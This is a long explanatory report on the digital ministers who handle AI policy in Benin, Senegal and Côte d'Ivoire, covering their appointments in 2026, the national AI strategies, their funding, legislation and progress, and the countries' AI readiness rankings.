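# The ministers responsible for AI in Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire

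## Who is responsible for AI in the three governments

Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire each have a national AI strategy, and in each country the minister for digital affairs is responsible for it. As of December 2026, those ministers are Mahuna Akplogan in Benin, Samba Diouf in Senegal and Djibril Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire. Ouattara entered the government in January 2026, Akplogan took over in May and Diouf in June.

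The three ministers are responsible for much more than AI. In November, Akplogan presented his ministry's 2027 budget to Benin's deputies and emphasized moving public services online (Tognon, 2026, *Bénin : de nouveaux services numériques annoncés pour les populations en 2027*). In October, Diouf urged postal workers to help transform La Poste, Senegal's postal service (Ba, 2026, *Samba Diouf appelle les postiers à se mobiliser pour transformer La Poste*). In his latest announcement, however, Ouattara said he wants to train more than 3,830 decision-makers and elected officials in AI (KOACI, 2026, *Le ministre Djibril Ouattara veut former plus de 3 830 décideurs*).

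### How AI reached the digital ministries

AI policy developed in the ministries that already managed the state's networks and data. In March 2023 Moussa Bocar Thiam, then Senegal's minister of communication, telecommunications and digital economy, was preparing a national data strategy with the German development agency GIZ and Smart Africa, an alliance of 36 African countries that works on digital policy. ITWeb's *Senegal teams up with Smart Africa to draw digital roadmap* (2023) describes a two-day workshop on data infrastructure, regulation, governance and use, all of which an AI strategy also has to address.

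The Ivorian ministry was in much the same position. In a press review of 26 September 2025, the Government of Côte d’Ivoire (2025) recorded that the minister, Ibrahim Kalil Konaté, had launched a platform for public bodies to exchange data. Twelve organisations were to join in the first phase, and the aim was a paperless administration by 2030. That week his director for innovation, start-ups and the private sector, Stéphane Kounandi Coulibaly, spoke for the country on innovation and AI at a panel in New York held alongside the United Nations General Assembly. In Benin, Aurélie Adam Soulé Zoumarou had worked on fibre-optic cable, data centres and online services for more than eight years before handing over to Akplogan.

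It makes some sense to put digital ministers in charge of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, held a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials from 12 African countries. *AI governance in Africa*, which came out of the workshop, lists poor access to infrastructure, connectivity and computing power among the obstacles that governments cite most consistently, and these are matters for a digital ministry. But governments in the region tend to prioritise AI for agriculture, health, education and public administration, which mostly fall under other ministers. The OECD found that AI duties were scattered across ministries and that coordination between them was at an early stage. A digital minister can therefore be responsible for the AI strategy but depend on other ministers for most of the results that farmers or patients would notice.

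### What a strategy binds, and what the Council of Ministers does

A national AI strategy commits a government politically and gives the responsible minister grounds to ask for money and staff. But it is not a law, so it cannot by itself oblige a company to disclose how its system works, give a citizen the right to contest an automated decision, create an offence or release public funds. For any of these, the government needs an act of parliament, a decree or a budget. A later government can also let a strategy lapse without repealing anything, which matters in these three countries because the minister has just changed in each.

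The OECD dates the adoption of the AI strategies to 2023 in Benin and Senegal and to 2025 in Côte d'Ivoire. Binding rules come from legislation. Most African countries already have data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity laws that bear on AI, and the OECD advises governments to review these laws and how well they enforce them before drafting new ones. Benin has both a data protection law and an authority to apply it. Article 550 of its Digital Code also makes it a crime to spread "false information", which a strategy cannot do. Noukpo (2026) mentions the article 550 offence in *Benin*, an article on the country's media.

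The Council of Ministers is the cabinet meeting, chaired by the president, that formally adopts strategies, decrees and bills. Much of its business is reports and instructions. At the Senegalese Council of 22 October 2025, the minister then in charge of digital affairs reported on efforts to speed up digital inclusion (Primature du Sénégal, 2025). At the meeting of 29 April 2026, the president told the ministers for foreign affairs, the economy and finance to propose a new strategy for international cooperation before the end of June (Vie-publique.sn, 2026). A strategy can begin this way, with the president setting a subject and a deadline. The ministers then draft the text and bring it back to the Council.

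Presidents also choose the ministers, including the digital ministers. In Benin the president is also head of government and appoints the cabinet by decree after consulting the National Assembly's bureau, its presiding officers. The preamble to Présidence du Bénin's *Décret n° 2025-327 du 26 juin 2025 portant composition du Gouvernement* (2025) sets out this procedure. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire have prime ministers, but their cabinet lists also take effect by decree. In 2026 each of the three presidents had a different reason to decide who would hold the digital post.

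### Benin: a new president and a new title

Benin's digital minister changed after an election. Romuald Wadagni succeeded Patrice Talon as president on 24 May 2026 and named his government by decree that evening, according to Benin Web TV, an online news outlet. Two days later, Adam Soulé Zoumarou handed the digital ministry to Akplogan at a ceremony in Cotonou.

The Government of Benin gives his full title as Minister for Digital Transformation and Innovation, "with responsibility for the national artificial intelligence strategy". Neither of his two counterparts has AI in their title. Benin Web TV's *1st Government* calls the new ministry the main novelty in the structure of the cabinet and the mention of AI a deliberate choice by Wadagni. It also says that digital affairs belonged to a broader department under Talon, which seems to conflict with the outlet's own profile of Adam Soulé Zoumarou.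 She joined the government in October 2017 as minister of digital economy and communication, but the profile says that from September 2019 her only portfolio was digital affairs and digitalisation. Africa CEO Forum's *Aurélie ADAM SOULE ZOUMAROU* credits her with rallying the sector in 2023 to develop the national AI strategy. Wadagni's change was therefore more to make one minister responsible by name for an existing strategy than to create a new field of government.

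Adam Soulé Zoumarou stayed in the cabinet as Minister for Communication, responsible for the Media. Talon had abolished the communication ministry in 2021 and given oversight of the media to its regulator, the HAAC. Noukpo reports that the two main media organisations welcomed the ministry's return as a "historic decision". Her most urgent issues now concern the press. Campaigners want the government to lift the suspension of the newspaper *La Gazette du Golfe* and revise article 550.

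On 1 June, Wadagni appointed a coordinator for a new strategic support office under his direct authority to speed up priority reforms and projects, according to Financial Afrik (2026). If he counts AI among those priorities, the presidency will follow Akplogan's work closely.

### Senegal: a prime minister's departure

Senegal's government changed without an election. Ousmane Sonko, who had formed his first cabinet in 2024, left office as prime minister, and a wave of resignations had followed by 5 June 2026, as Seneweb reported in *Ministère de l’Énergie : un expert minier claque la porte après avoir* (2026). Issa, in *Senegal*, describes a tense stand-off between the presidency on one side and Sonko and the party Pastef on the other. On the evening of 1 June, the secretary general of the presidency read out the decree appointing a 30-member government under a new prime minister, Ahmadou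 Al Aminou Lo. Several of Sonko's ministers kept their jobs, but Diouf replaced Alioune Sall, who had run digital affairs since Sonko's first cabinet (listed in SenePlus' *SONKO DÉVOILE SON GOUVERNEMENT*).

Sall had been minister of communication, telecommunications and digital affairs, a portfolio that the new government divided. The CIA's directory of foreign governments lists Bakary Sarr as minister of communication, relations with institutions and government spokesman, and Diouf as minister of telecommunications and digital affairs. Njoya (2026), in *Senegal Appoints Samba Diouf as Telecommunications and Digital Economy Minister*, took the split as a sign of the importance the authorities give to technology and digital sovereignty, meaning the state's control over its own data, computing infrastructure and digital services. Diouf, as might be expected of a new minister, interpreted it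 the same way when he took over from Sall on 11 June, as Dakaractu reported in *Passation de service au ministère des Télécommunications*. A clearer benefit is that the telecommunications minister has more time for the rest of the portfolio, because he no longer oversees the press.

He also told Sall that the new team had no excuse for not doing better, and promised results that people would notice in their daily lives. His main task is to carry out the New Deal Technologique, the general digital plan that Sonko's government launched in 2025. Njoya names AI as a priority, along with cybersecurity, digital identity and support for start-ups.

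### Côte d'Ivoire: a reshuffle

The change was smallest in Côte d'Ivoire. Alassane Ouattara stayed in power after the 2025 presidential election and reshuffled Prime Minister Robert Beugré Mambé's cabinet on 23 January 2026. He kept most senior ministers and made his brother Téné Birahima Ouattara vice prime minister while keeping him as defence minister, as Reuters reported in *Ivory Coast president appoints brother as vice prime minister* (2026). News Central's *President Ouattara Appoints Brother as Vice-PM* counts five newcomers in a government of 34, including Djibril Ouattara. Konaté moved to trade, industry and handicrafts, according to the cabinet list in Financial Afrik.

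Konaté had been minister of digital transition and digitalisation. His successor is minister of digital transition and technological innovation, according to the French list that Financial Afrik (2026) published on the day. "Technological innovation" replaced "digitalisation", which had added little to "digital transition". The ministry already had a director for innovation under Konaté, so the words the president added to the title describe work its staff were already doing.

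AI was not prominent at the start of Djibril Ouattara's term. *Côte d'Ivoire Appoints Djibril Ouattara as Minister of Digital Transition* (Njoya, 2026) lists what the government expected of him: online administration, cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, faster broadband, preparation for 5G, better rural coverage and support for start-ups. AI is not on the list. In March he announced five priorities for the year, including wider internet access and better collection of state revenue, according to *Digital Transition and Technological Innovation* (2026). The plan to train officials in AI came eight months later.

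### The office-holders since 2022

| Minister | Title | In office | Predecessor and career | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benin** | | | | |
| Aurélie Adam Soulé Zoumarou | Digital Economy and Communication; from September 2019, Digital Affairs and Digitalisation | October 2017 to 26 May 2026 | Succeeded Rafiatou Monrou. Telecoms engineer; worked at SFR, Accenture, Benin's telecoms regulator and the mobile industry body GSMA | Benin Web TV |
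| Mahuna Akplogan | Digital Transformation and Innovation, with responsibility for the national AI strategy | From 26 May 2026 | Succeeded Adam Soulé Zoumarou. Computer engineer with a doctorate in AI; company founder | Government of Benin; Benin Web TV |
| **Senegal** | | | | |
| Moussa Bocar Thiam | Communication, Telecommunications and Digital Economy | In office in March 2023 | Worked on the national data strategy | ITWeb |
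| Alioune Sall | Communication, Telecommunications and Digital Affairs | 2024 to 11 June 2026 | Came in with Sonko's first cabinet | SenePlus; Dakaractu |
| Samba Diouf | Telecommunications and Digital Affairs | From 11 June 2026 (appointed 1 June) | Succeeded Sall. Technology executive; digital adviser to the president | Njoya; Dakaractu |
| **Côte d'Ivoire** | | | | |
| Ibrahim Kalil Konaté | Digital Transition and Digitalisation | October 2023 to 23 January 2026 | Now minister of trade, industry and handicrafts | Njoya; Government of Côte d’Ivoire |
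| Djibril Ouattara | Digital Transition and Technological Innovation | From 23 January 2026 | Succeeded Konaté. Telecoms executive | Njoya; Financial Afrik |

The three ministers now in office have different kinds of experience with the technology. Akplogan has a research background. He left Benin for France in 2001, where he earned an engineering degree at Compiègne and, in 2013, a doctorate at Toulouse on combinatorial optimisation (finding the best choice among very many) and machine learning. He then worked for French companies. He co-founded iSHEERO, an association of data science and AI specialists, in 2019 and Finco Digital, a financial technology firm, in 2024. In August 2024 he joined Sèmè City, the state-backed innovation hub in Cotonou. Benin Web TV also reports that he argues for bringing AI into education in African languages.

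Diouf spent most of his career working for technology suppliers (Huawei, IBM, Oracle, Atos and Ericsson) and led digital projects for public administrations, telecoms operators and banks. Over more than twenty years, Djibril Ouattara headed the mobile operator MTN's subsidiaries in Congo and then in Côte d'Ivoire, and held senior posts at the broadcaster Canal+ and at a Togolese operator. He has an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

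### Where the three countries rank

Comparisons of such governments usually use the Government AI Readiness Index, a yearly ranking of how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The British consultancy Oxford Insights (2026) compiles the index, and in January 2026 it replaced the month-old first version of the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition scores 195 governments on 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, adoption in the public sector, development and diffusion, and resilience.

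Senegal ranks 97th in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index. Mauritius, which adopted its AI strategy in 2018, before any other country in the OECD's list of African strategies, ranks 71st. Channels TV's *Nigeria Ranked 72nd On 2025 Global Govt AI Readiness Index* gives both rankings and names ten African countries in the world's top hundred, the lowest being Tunisia at 99th. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire are not among the ten, so both probably rank outside the top hundred. However, the list may be incomplete, because it also omits Egypt, another early adopter of an AI strategy.

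A high AI readiness ranking is evidence of preparation, but a government can earn part of it by publishing policy documents. Nigeria ranks 35th in the world for policy capacity, after publishing detailed AI policy documents, but 72nd overall. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* identifies governance capacity, data and skills as the main differences between countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest average score of the nine regions, 28.04, and Channels TV attributes the region's weakness to computing infrastructure, electricity and low use of AI inside government.

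## Benin: the 2023–2027 strategy and the ministers who have run it

Akplogan took over a strategy with about a year and a half left to run. The Council of Ministers had adopted Benin's *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy 2023-2027*, known by its French initials as the SNIAM, on 18 January 2023. In it, the Ministry of Digital Affairs and Digitalization set out a rather vague vision: by 2027 Benin should "enjoy a high profile thanks to artificial intelligence" and use AI for growth in strategic sectors, "in an opportunistic approach". In practice, this mostly meant giving priority to projects that already had a prototype and promised a large effect.

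### Three phases, four programmes and 123 actions

The ministry divided the work into three phases. In the first, it would organise Benin's existing AI projects and build AI systems for a set of specific tasks ("use cases"), such as spotting forged birth certificates. In the second, it would train people, support research institutes and start-ups, and adapt the law. In the third, Benin would export its expertise. A chart in the French version, the Ministère du Numérique et de la Digitalisation du Bénin's *Stratégie Nationale d’Intelligence Artificielle et des Mégadonnées 2023-2027*, places the effects of the first phase in year 1, the second in years 2 and 3, and the third in years 4 and 5. On that schedule, Benin entered the final phase in January 2026, and Beninese companies should soon be leading the country's AI sector.

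Four programmes run across the phases.

| Programme | Actions the plan describes | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions | Set up the steering bodies; carry out preparatory studies; equip the national data centre with AI services; build and deploy AI systems | Number of working AI systems; number of sectors covered |
| Skills | Bring AI and data into the education system; train officials, companies and users in AI; train them in data management | Number of people trained; number of training activities |
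| Research and business support | Equip universities; strengthen the bodies that support start-ups; cooperate with foreign institutions; organise AI events | Partnerships; companies financed; events held |
| Governance | Legislate on ethics and liability; create a controlled environment; set procedures for collecting and sharing data | Legislation adopted; environment operating; data procedures complete by year 4 |

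The table contains 14 actions, but the foreword to the strategy announces 123, which the ministry never lists. An appendix describes about 60 use cases, but counting each of them as an action would still bring the total to under 75. The 123 may refer to individual projects or steps within the 14 actions. Without a list, nobody outside the ministry can check how many of the 123 are complete, so the 14 are the more useful measure of progress.

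The ministry also committed to "results-based management", which it defined as a focus on achievements rather than activities, with clear targets. Most of its indicators measure activities, and few have numerical targets.

### Following one use case: crop disease

The ministry wanted to photograph fields by drone and have an AI system pick out the diseased plants, so that farmers would not need to spray the whole crop with pesticide. It rated this use case low for technical difficulty, high for data difficulty and high for impact. A low technical rating means that suitable models already exist. The obstacle was the shortage of good images and the work of preparing them. The ratings are not very consistent, however. A separate entry for detecting rice diseases has a high technical rating and no data rating.

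The first requirement is computing. The ministry planned to add AI services to the national data centre within nine months, with storage for large amounts of raw data and shared tools for training and running models. Until that was ready, projects could rent cloud services within the limits of the law. The data would come from suppliers such as the agriculture ministry and INRAB, the national agricultural research institute. The timetable spread the procedures for collecting and sharing data over years 2 to 4, so the part that the ministry rated hardest was not due to be complete until 2026.

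The agriculture ministry would run the project, since each ministry is responsible for AI in its own field. Specifications would be written before a supplier was chosen, with preference for Beninese companies or groups that include one. To get prototypes quickly, the ministry suggested using Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions, with local firms as intermediaries.

A finished detector would raise the number of working AI systems by one and add agriculture to the sectors covered, whether or not farmers harvested more. The appendix proposes crop yield as the measure for this use case, which is a much better test, but the programme's indicators don't include it.

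It is unclear whether the government ever ordered the detector. *La technologie comme levier transverse*, which appears to be part of Wadagni's 2026 election programme, still lists crop-protection drones among the first technologies to deploy.

### The controlled environment and the law that should follow

A controlled environment is a legal arrangement that lets AI projects run with fewer formalities while permanent rules are being prepared. According to the ministry, articles 406, 407 and 408 of the Digital Code already allow the authorities to publish simplified standards for processing data, or to exempt projects from some of the formalities normally required beforehand. The ministry expected the work to take six months. Its timetable puts the work in year 3 (2025), although the text of the plan also lists the controlled environment among the tasks of the first phase.

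The permanent rules would go into the Digital Code and the Criminal Code, and cover ethics and liability for harm caused by AI systems. The ministry took Book V of the Digital Code, on personal data, as its model. It wanted to require impact assessments and the monitoring of AI systems throughout their use, but did not decide which body would do the monitoring. The timetable schedules this legislation for years 3 and 4, which end this month.

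The government has probably taken neither step, though the evidence is indirect. When Benin's contact person submitted the strategy to the OECD's policy database in April 2026, the entry still described the legal texts as planned, though it may only paraphrase the strategy. In June the state digital agency, ASIN, warned that more and more officials were using generative AI on their own initiative and without a formal framework. ASIN's *Billet juridique sur l’usage des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2026) recommends a binding charter for officials, an impact assessment and a declaration to the data protection authority. ASIN did not mention a controlled environment, which might ease such formalities. It is still possible that the government issued a decree that attracted little attention.

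What appears to be Wadagni's election programme promises a law on where data must be stored and another on industrial innovation, with tax exemptions and intellectual property rules. It does not include a law on AI ethics or liability.

### The money

The ministry estimated that the SNIAM would cost about 4.68 billion CFA francs over five years (7.1 million euros at the fixed rate of 655.957 francs to the euro), or 936 million francs a year. The average for each of its 123 actions is about 38 million francs (58,000 euros). That might pay for a study or a prototype, but probably not for a national system and its upkeep.

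The 4.68 billion is an estimate, and no one has guaranteed the money. The ministry hoped to raise it from the state, Beninese companies and savers, foreign aid and foreign investors, and listed failure to do so among the plan's main risks. Building an economic and financial model was one of the strategy's first tasks, so the ministry published the total before doing the detailed costing.

Akplogan's whole ministry has a planned budget of 11.59 billion francs for 2027. The five-year AI plan would cost about 40% of that, but the ministry's budget also covers networks, online services and running costs, and the SNIAM relies partly on outside money. According to Tognon, the closest budget line is innovation and technologies, at 798 million francs. That is less than the SNIAM's average yearly cost, though some AI work could come under the 5.05 billion francs for digital transformation.

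The 2027 budget is almost 30% smaller than the 2026 budget of 16.48 billion francs. Most of the fall is due to the removal of one project, PITN2R, which had 6.5 billion francs of external finance. Excluding external finance, national spending on the sector rises by 16%.

### Steering and evaluation

The digital ministry steers the SNIAM as a whole, and a conference of chief information officers advises it. Other ministries run the AI projects in their own fields, with help from ASIN. This arrangement keeps the projects near the people who know the problems, but the digital minister has to rely on colleagues for information about the projects.

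Luxembourg is funding BeDigital, a cybersecurity, digital services and innovation programme worth 8.5 million euros over three years, more than the entire estimated cost of the SNIAM. The *Rapport d’évaluation intermédiaire du programme BEN/006* (2026), which the firm Artemis prepared for Luxembourg's development agency, LuxDev, covers the programme up to November 2025. Artemis found that the digital ministry seemed to know little about some activities, even though it chaired the technical committee, which suggests that keeping the ministry informed is a weak point. It also reported slow procurement and a high turnover of skilled public staff, both of which could also delay AI projects under the SNIAM.

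The SNIAM requires an evaluation every year, so three should have been due by April 2026. In the OECD database entry *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy 2023–2027* (2026), Benin's contact person answered "Not yet, but an evaluation is foreseen" when asked whether the strategy had been evaluated. Without an evaluation, there is no public account of what the state has spent on the plan or which actions are behind schedule.

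The plan's only outside benchmark is Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, on which Benin is supposed to match Mauritius by the end of the strategy. Benin probably still ranks below Mauritius. The comparison will be awkward because the ministry defined its target using the index's three old headings, and Oxford Insights now uses six.

### What exists so far

The best-known product is GPT.BJ, a chatbot that answers questions about Benin's tax, digital, labour and penal codes. ASIN developed it, and the government launched it in 2023 at the second Digital Entrepreneurship and AI Fair. In a case study for the International Science Council, *Anticipating the impacts of artificial intelligence on West Africa’s aspiring digital services* (2025), the ministry presented it as part of carrying out the SNIAM. In May 2026 Benin Web TV still counted GPT.BJ among the projects that Akplogan would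 need to continue. Neither source gives the number of users or the accuracy of the answers, which matters a great deal for a tool that explains the law.

The work on Fon, one of Benin's national languages, is further along than anything else on the ministry's list of use cases. The SNIAM includes speech recognition and translation for people who do not speak or write French, with a medium rating for technical difficulty and high ratings for data and impact. JaimeMaLangue ("I love my language"), a project that addresses the data problem, collected 700 hours of recordings from 2,507 people in all twelve departments in one year, Tognon reports. Contributors receive a small mobile payment for each batch of validated recordings. The ministry told deputies that the resulting system reduced errors four times as much as the best existing model, a claim that is hard to interpret without the error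 rates. The ministry has also trialled 19 voice services in health, agriculture, trade and administrative procedures, and it plans to open some public services by voice in 2027.

Training is harder to credit to the strategy. The Institute of Mathematics and Physical Sciences has offered a master's degree in data science since 2020 and had produced about twenty graduates by the time of the case study. A private foundation has run an AI summer school for around a hundred young people since 2021. Both programmes began before the SNIAM. The first AI fair, which drew over 2,500 visitors in July 2022, also predated the SNIAM, but the ministry recorded it as carrying out one of the strategy's actions.

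The Gouvernement du Bénin's *Le Bénin lance les Olympiades Nationales d’Intelligence Artificielle* presents the newer national AI olympiad as part of the SNIAM. In its first edition, 150 young people took part, and Benin later won a bronze medal at the 2026 international olympiad. BeDigital has added an AI hackathon with 60 participants. Such events find talented people but do not give them jobs or computing power.

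Other ministers are also involved in AI. In November 2026 the higher education minister, Sèdami Medegan Fagla, attended a forum in Wuhan at which Benin became the first pilot country for an AI training initiative with UNESCO's support, according to the Gouvernement du Bénin's *Intelligence artificielle et Innovation*.

### Adam Soulé Zoumarou's position on AI

Adam Soulé Zoumarou treated AI as the next stage of the digital programme she was already running. Her ministry's magazine, Bénin Numérique (2023), presented the new strategy as President Talon's "great vision", and in her editorial she credited him with driving the country's digital transformation. In March 2024 she chaired a round table in Cotonou with the president of Canada's Senate, Raymonde Gagné. Bénin Numérique reported that the government was looking for ways to use AI in agriculture, health and education.

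Her ministry's documents are more specific about sovereignty. In the case study for the International Science Council, the ministry argued that Benin's new networks and platforms would generate huge amounts of data, and that the country needed AI to keep the value of that data in its own economy. The SNIAM's preference for local suppliers follows from the same argument. When she left office, Adam Soulé Zoumarou described digital sovereignty differently, as resting on cybersecurity and digital identity.

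Under her, the ministry also accepted that AI needed rules, acknowledging in the strategy that nobody was overseeing AI systems in Benin and that questions of ethics and liability were unresolved. In November 2025 ministers from the region adopted the Cotonou Declaration, which sets a 2030 target for harmonised frameworks on AI, data and cybersecurity (World Bank, 2025). That is four or five years later than the target Benin had set for its own law.

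### Akplogan and the "augmented state"

At the handover in May, Akplogan promised to "continue and amplify the ongoing momentum" and said that AI must above all serve Beninese citizens. He had already worked on one part of this, language, when he spoke for JaimeMaLangue while at Sèmè City. Jumelages-Partenariats' *Benin launches "JaimeMaLangue"* quotes him: "When technology finally speaks like us, that's when true innovation begins."

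Akplogan gave a fuller account of his views on 25 June 2026, when he opened a conference of information security officers in Cotonou. The Gouvernement du Bénin's *Deuxième conférence des RSSI* summarises the speech, whose theme was the "augmented state", one that uses AI, connected devices and other new technologies to govern with better judgement and serve people more accurately. He warned that digitising also exposes a country, because the more a state knows and the faster it decides, the more it has to protect. He compared the security officers' job to guarding state knowledge in the old kingdom of Abomey, and said that Benin must remain master of its own intelligence.

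For Akplogan, then, the main risk is losing control of data and systems to attackers or outsiders. That emphasis is reasonable for an audience of security officers, but the summary doesn't cover who would be liable, or how a citizen could object, if a well-protected system made a bad decision about a benefit claim or a job application. ASIN's June note is more practical about sovereignty, and recommends hosting data in Benin or somewhere with equivalent protection, forbidding suppliers to train their models on it, and using several suppliers to avoid dependence on one.

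Akplogan's main foreign mission on AI was to Addis Ababa from 4 to 8 August, three weeks after Wadagni met Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. The delegation and the Ethiopian innovation ministry shared their experience of digital identity, data governance, cybersecurity and AI. Akplogan also visited MESOB, an Ethiopian public service scheme, and praised how the country had modernised its services, according to allAfrica's *Le Bénin s'inspire des expériences de l'Éthiopie pour accélérer sa transformation numérique* (2026). The official account, the Gouvernement du Bénin's *Le Bénin et l’Éthiopie renforcent leur coopération dans le numérique et l’innovation*, mentions no signed agreement, budget or joint project.

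### The same strategy or a new one?

When Akplogan took office, Benin Web TV reported that the national AI strategy "had not yet been made public in detail". If this refers to the SNIAM, it is wrong, because the full text was already online and CIO Mag (2025) had published an article on it in its November 2025 issue. Benin Web TV may have meant a newer document, but none appears in the accounts of Akplogan's speeches or of his 2027 budget.

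For now he seems to be carrying out the SNIAM. In his June speech he listed Benin's AI strategy among the achievements to defend, and the government launched this year's olympiads as part of it. The new projects in his 2027 programme are mostly general digital ones, such as the "Innobox" innovation spaces in Parakou and Porto-Novo.

Benin is preparing broader digital plans. In February 2026, under Adam Soulé Zoumarou, the ministry held a seminar on a digital vision for 2031. Participants raised poor connectivity, the digital divide, data protection and support for small firms, and the discussions were supposed to lead to a reference document, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital*. In July the new government began work on a roadmap for digital identity, payments and secure data exchange, according to Tognon's *Le ministre Mahuna Akplogan échange avec l’Éthiopie sur l’IA et le numérique* (2026).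 These plans could absorb AI policy without explicitly replacing the SNIAM.

Some revision of the SNIAM looks likely, because the ministry based it on a national development plan that ended in 2025 and a government action programme that ends this year. In August, the government was preparing a new action programme. Deputies have also asked for AI to become part of national planning, and the ministry says it is following up that recommendation closely.

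## Senegal: the 2023 strategy and the plans that followed it

Moussa Bocar Thiam's ministry produced Senegal's 2023 AI strategy under President Macky Sall. The strategy has two years left to run, but the government has already dropped the development plan it was based on. Since February 2025, AI policy has mostly followed the New Deal Technologique, the ten-year digital plan of Sall's successor, Bassirou Diomaye Faye.

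### What the ministry planned in 2023

The OECD's policy database summarises the strategy in *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026). The strategy's first objective is to make AI a catalyst for the Plan Sénégal Émergent, Macky Sall's development plan. The others are "AI for Good"; AI that people can trust; and "Ubuntu" and an exemplary Senegal, which apparently refers to solidarity within West Africa. The strategy pursues these objectives through six "orientations" and 52 actions, which cover skills, bringing research to market, a national AI cluster, a West African hub, AI for the whole population, and trust.

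The strategy's main measurable target is to train about 90,000 people, from students to decision-makers, in data science and AI by 2028. That would mean about 18,000 a year starting in 2024. The New Deal's later target is 100,000 graduates in all digital subjects by 2034, or about 10,000 a year. A short course for an official presumably counts towards the first target but not the second, which makes the first easier to reach and less informative.

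The ministry also planned an AI research and training institute, a cluster by the end of 2025, an AI governance body and a national ethics committee. A "data lake" would hold public and private data, organised by sector.

The ministry complained that most of Senegal's relevant legislation was more than ten years old, had gaps on AI, and was too protective to encourage innovation. The proposed remedies were impact assessments for high-risk systems, which would add obligations, and controlled environments, which would ease obligations during trials.

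Thiam's national data strategy, which also runs to 2028, is more specific about legislation. The Government of Senegal's *Résumé de la Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal* gives AI as its example of a subject with no regulation. The ministry was to draft a data law that would also cover AI, and the data protection authority was to update the 2008 personal data law. The data strategy also makes its own proposal for an ethics or monitoring committee, and one of its measures is to write a national AI strategy. As of August 2026, Senegal still needed a suitable regulatory framework for AI, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026).

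### Adoption, money and French support

It is unclear whether the Council of Ministers formally adopted the AI strategy. The OECD's workshop report gives 2023 as the year of adoption, and according to the database entry, the ministry published the strategy that year. But the database's country page, *AI initiatives from Senegal*, gives 2024 as the start year. The database has no date for a Council decision or for the release of the full text. Senegal's contact person added the entry in April 2026 and answered "No" when asked whether anyone had evaluated the strategy.

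The OECD entry mentions dedicated public funding for research and start-ups but gives no amount. Aïssatou Jeanne Ndiaye, then the ministry's director of information technology, listed funding first among the difficulties while her colleagues were still finishing the text. In SenePlus' *L'IA est un monde où on n'est pas obligé d'être un pays*, she named agriculture, spatial data and urban transport as the first areas for AI, and said the list might change after consultation.

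France helped to write the strategy and then paid for some of the early work. The Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025) describes how Expertise France, the French state's technical cooperation agency, helped to develop the strategy and put it into practice. In Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), Mathieu Bécue, who handles innovation and the digital economy at the French embassy in Dakar, describes Sen Hub IA, a programme the embassy launched in May 2024 to train teachers and young graduates, improve access to data, support start-ups and interest public bodies in buying AI systems. Bécue says that Senegalese organisations proposed and approved every activity the programme funds, which would mean that its priorities are set locally.

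### A strategy without its development plan

Faye's government replaced the Plan Sénégal Émergent with a national transformation agenda called Senegal 2050, so the AI strategy's first objective no longer made sense. Most of the strategy's 52 actions would be just as useful under another plan, but a minister seeking funding could no longer present it as part of the government's main programme.

In May 2025, Ismaïla Camara, a columnist for Socialnetlink, called for an urgent revision of the AI strategy to tie it to the New Deal and Senegal 2050's priority sectors. The government does not seem to have produced one. In August 2026, Senegal sent a paper to a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Its abstract, *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (ITU, 2026), still describes the 2023–2028 strategy as the main part of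 the country's AI governance.

### AI in the New Deal Technologique

The New Deal has four axes: digital sovereignty, online public services, the digital economy and African leadership. AI has its own heading under the digital economy, with four commitments in the Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique*:

- a national regulatory and ethical framework
- a faster route to market for AI suited to local needs, such as farming, health and the informal economy
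- data centres, supercomputers and shared development tools
- a role for Senegal in the global governance of AI.

Much of this comes from the 2023 strategy. Alioune Sall, the minister who launched the New Deal, kept the English phrase "From Lab to Market" from one of Thiam's six orientations. The biggest change is that Sall's ministry planned a single central structure for cybersecurity and AI, to pool resources, instead of the AI governance body and ethics committee that Thiam's ministry wanted. That may save money and require fewer specialists, who are scarce, but urgent security work could crowd out questions such as whether an automated decision was fair.

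The New Deal also reviews the previous digital plan, which covered 2016 to 2025. Sall's ministry put the plan's overall completion rate at 19%, with 12% for its 69 projects and 36% for its 28 reforms. Those percentages are consistent with 8 completed projects and 10 completed reforms, or 18 of 97 items. The ministry blamed weak steering, incompatible systems and duplicated spending, and described the investment as "colossal".

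Aïssatou Jeanne Ndiaye had said in her SenePlus interview that the same plan was 70% complete. She may have counted projects under way, while her successors counted only finished ones. A new government also has an obvious reason to judge the old one harshly. The gap is too wide to accept either figure without checking, and it is a good argument for evaluating the AI strategy independently.

The New Deal would cost nearly 1,100 billion CFA francs (about 1.68 billion euros) between 2025 and 2034, according to *Cloud souverain et IA* (Ba, 2026). Biometric Update's *Gates Foundation fuels Senegal's digital transformation with $10M* gives 1.7 billion dollars, and We Are Tech Africa's *Gates Foundation commits over 10 million to Senegal's tech New Deal* (2025) gives 2 billion. Exchange rates may explain the difference. These figures cover the whole plan, so they are little guide to spending on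 AI. We Are Tech Africa also reported in September 2025 that only 155 million dollars still had to be raised. If so, over 90% of the money was in place seven months after the launch, which seems optimistic for a ten-year plan.

### July and August 2026: Geneva and Tokyo

Samba Diouf attended his first large international event on AI less than four weeks after he took office. On 6 July he co-chaired a session of the Global AI Dialogue in Geneva for Senegal. The theme was how to narrow the gaps between countries through training, access and basic digital infrastructure, as Ndongo reported in *Dialogue mondial sur l'IA*.

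The next day Diouf read a joint statement for a global network of centres that build AI skills and capacity, with members in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya and other countries. He called for "concrete, voluntary and inclusive" cooperation, and asked governments, universities, philanthropists and companies to support the network with money and expertise. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), a press agency report of 8 July, adds that he welcomed the UN secretary-general's proposals for a global AI fund and a platform to coordinate donors. He was speaking for the whole network, so the statement is only partial evidence of his own priorities, though Senegal would benefit from almost everything in it.

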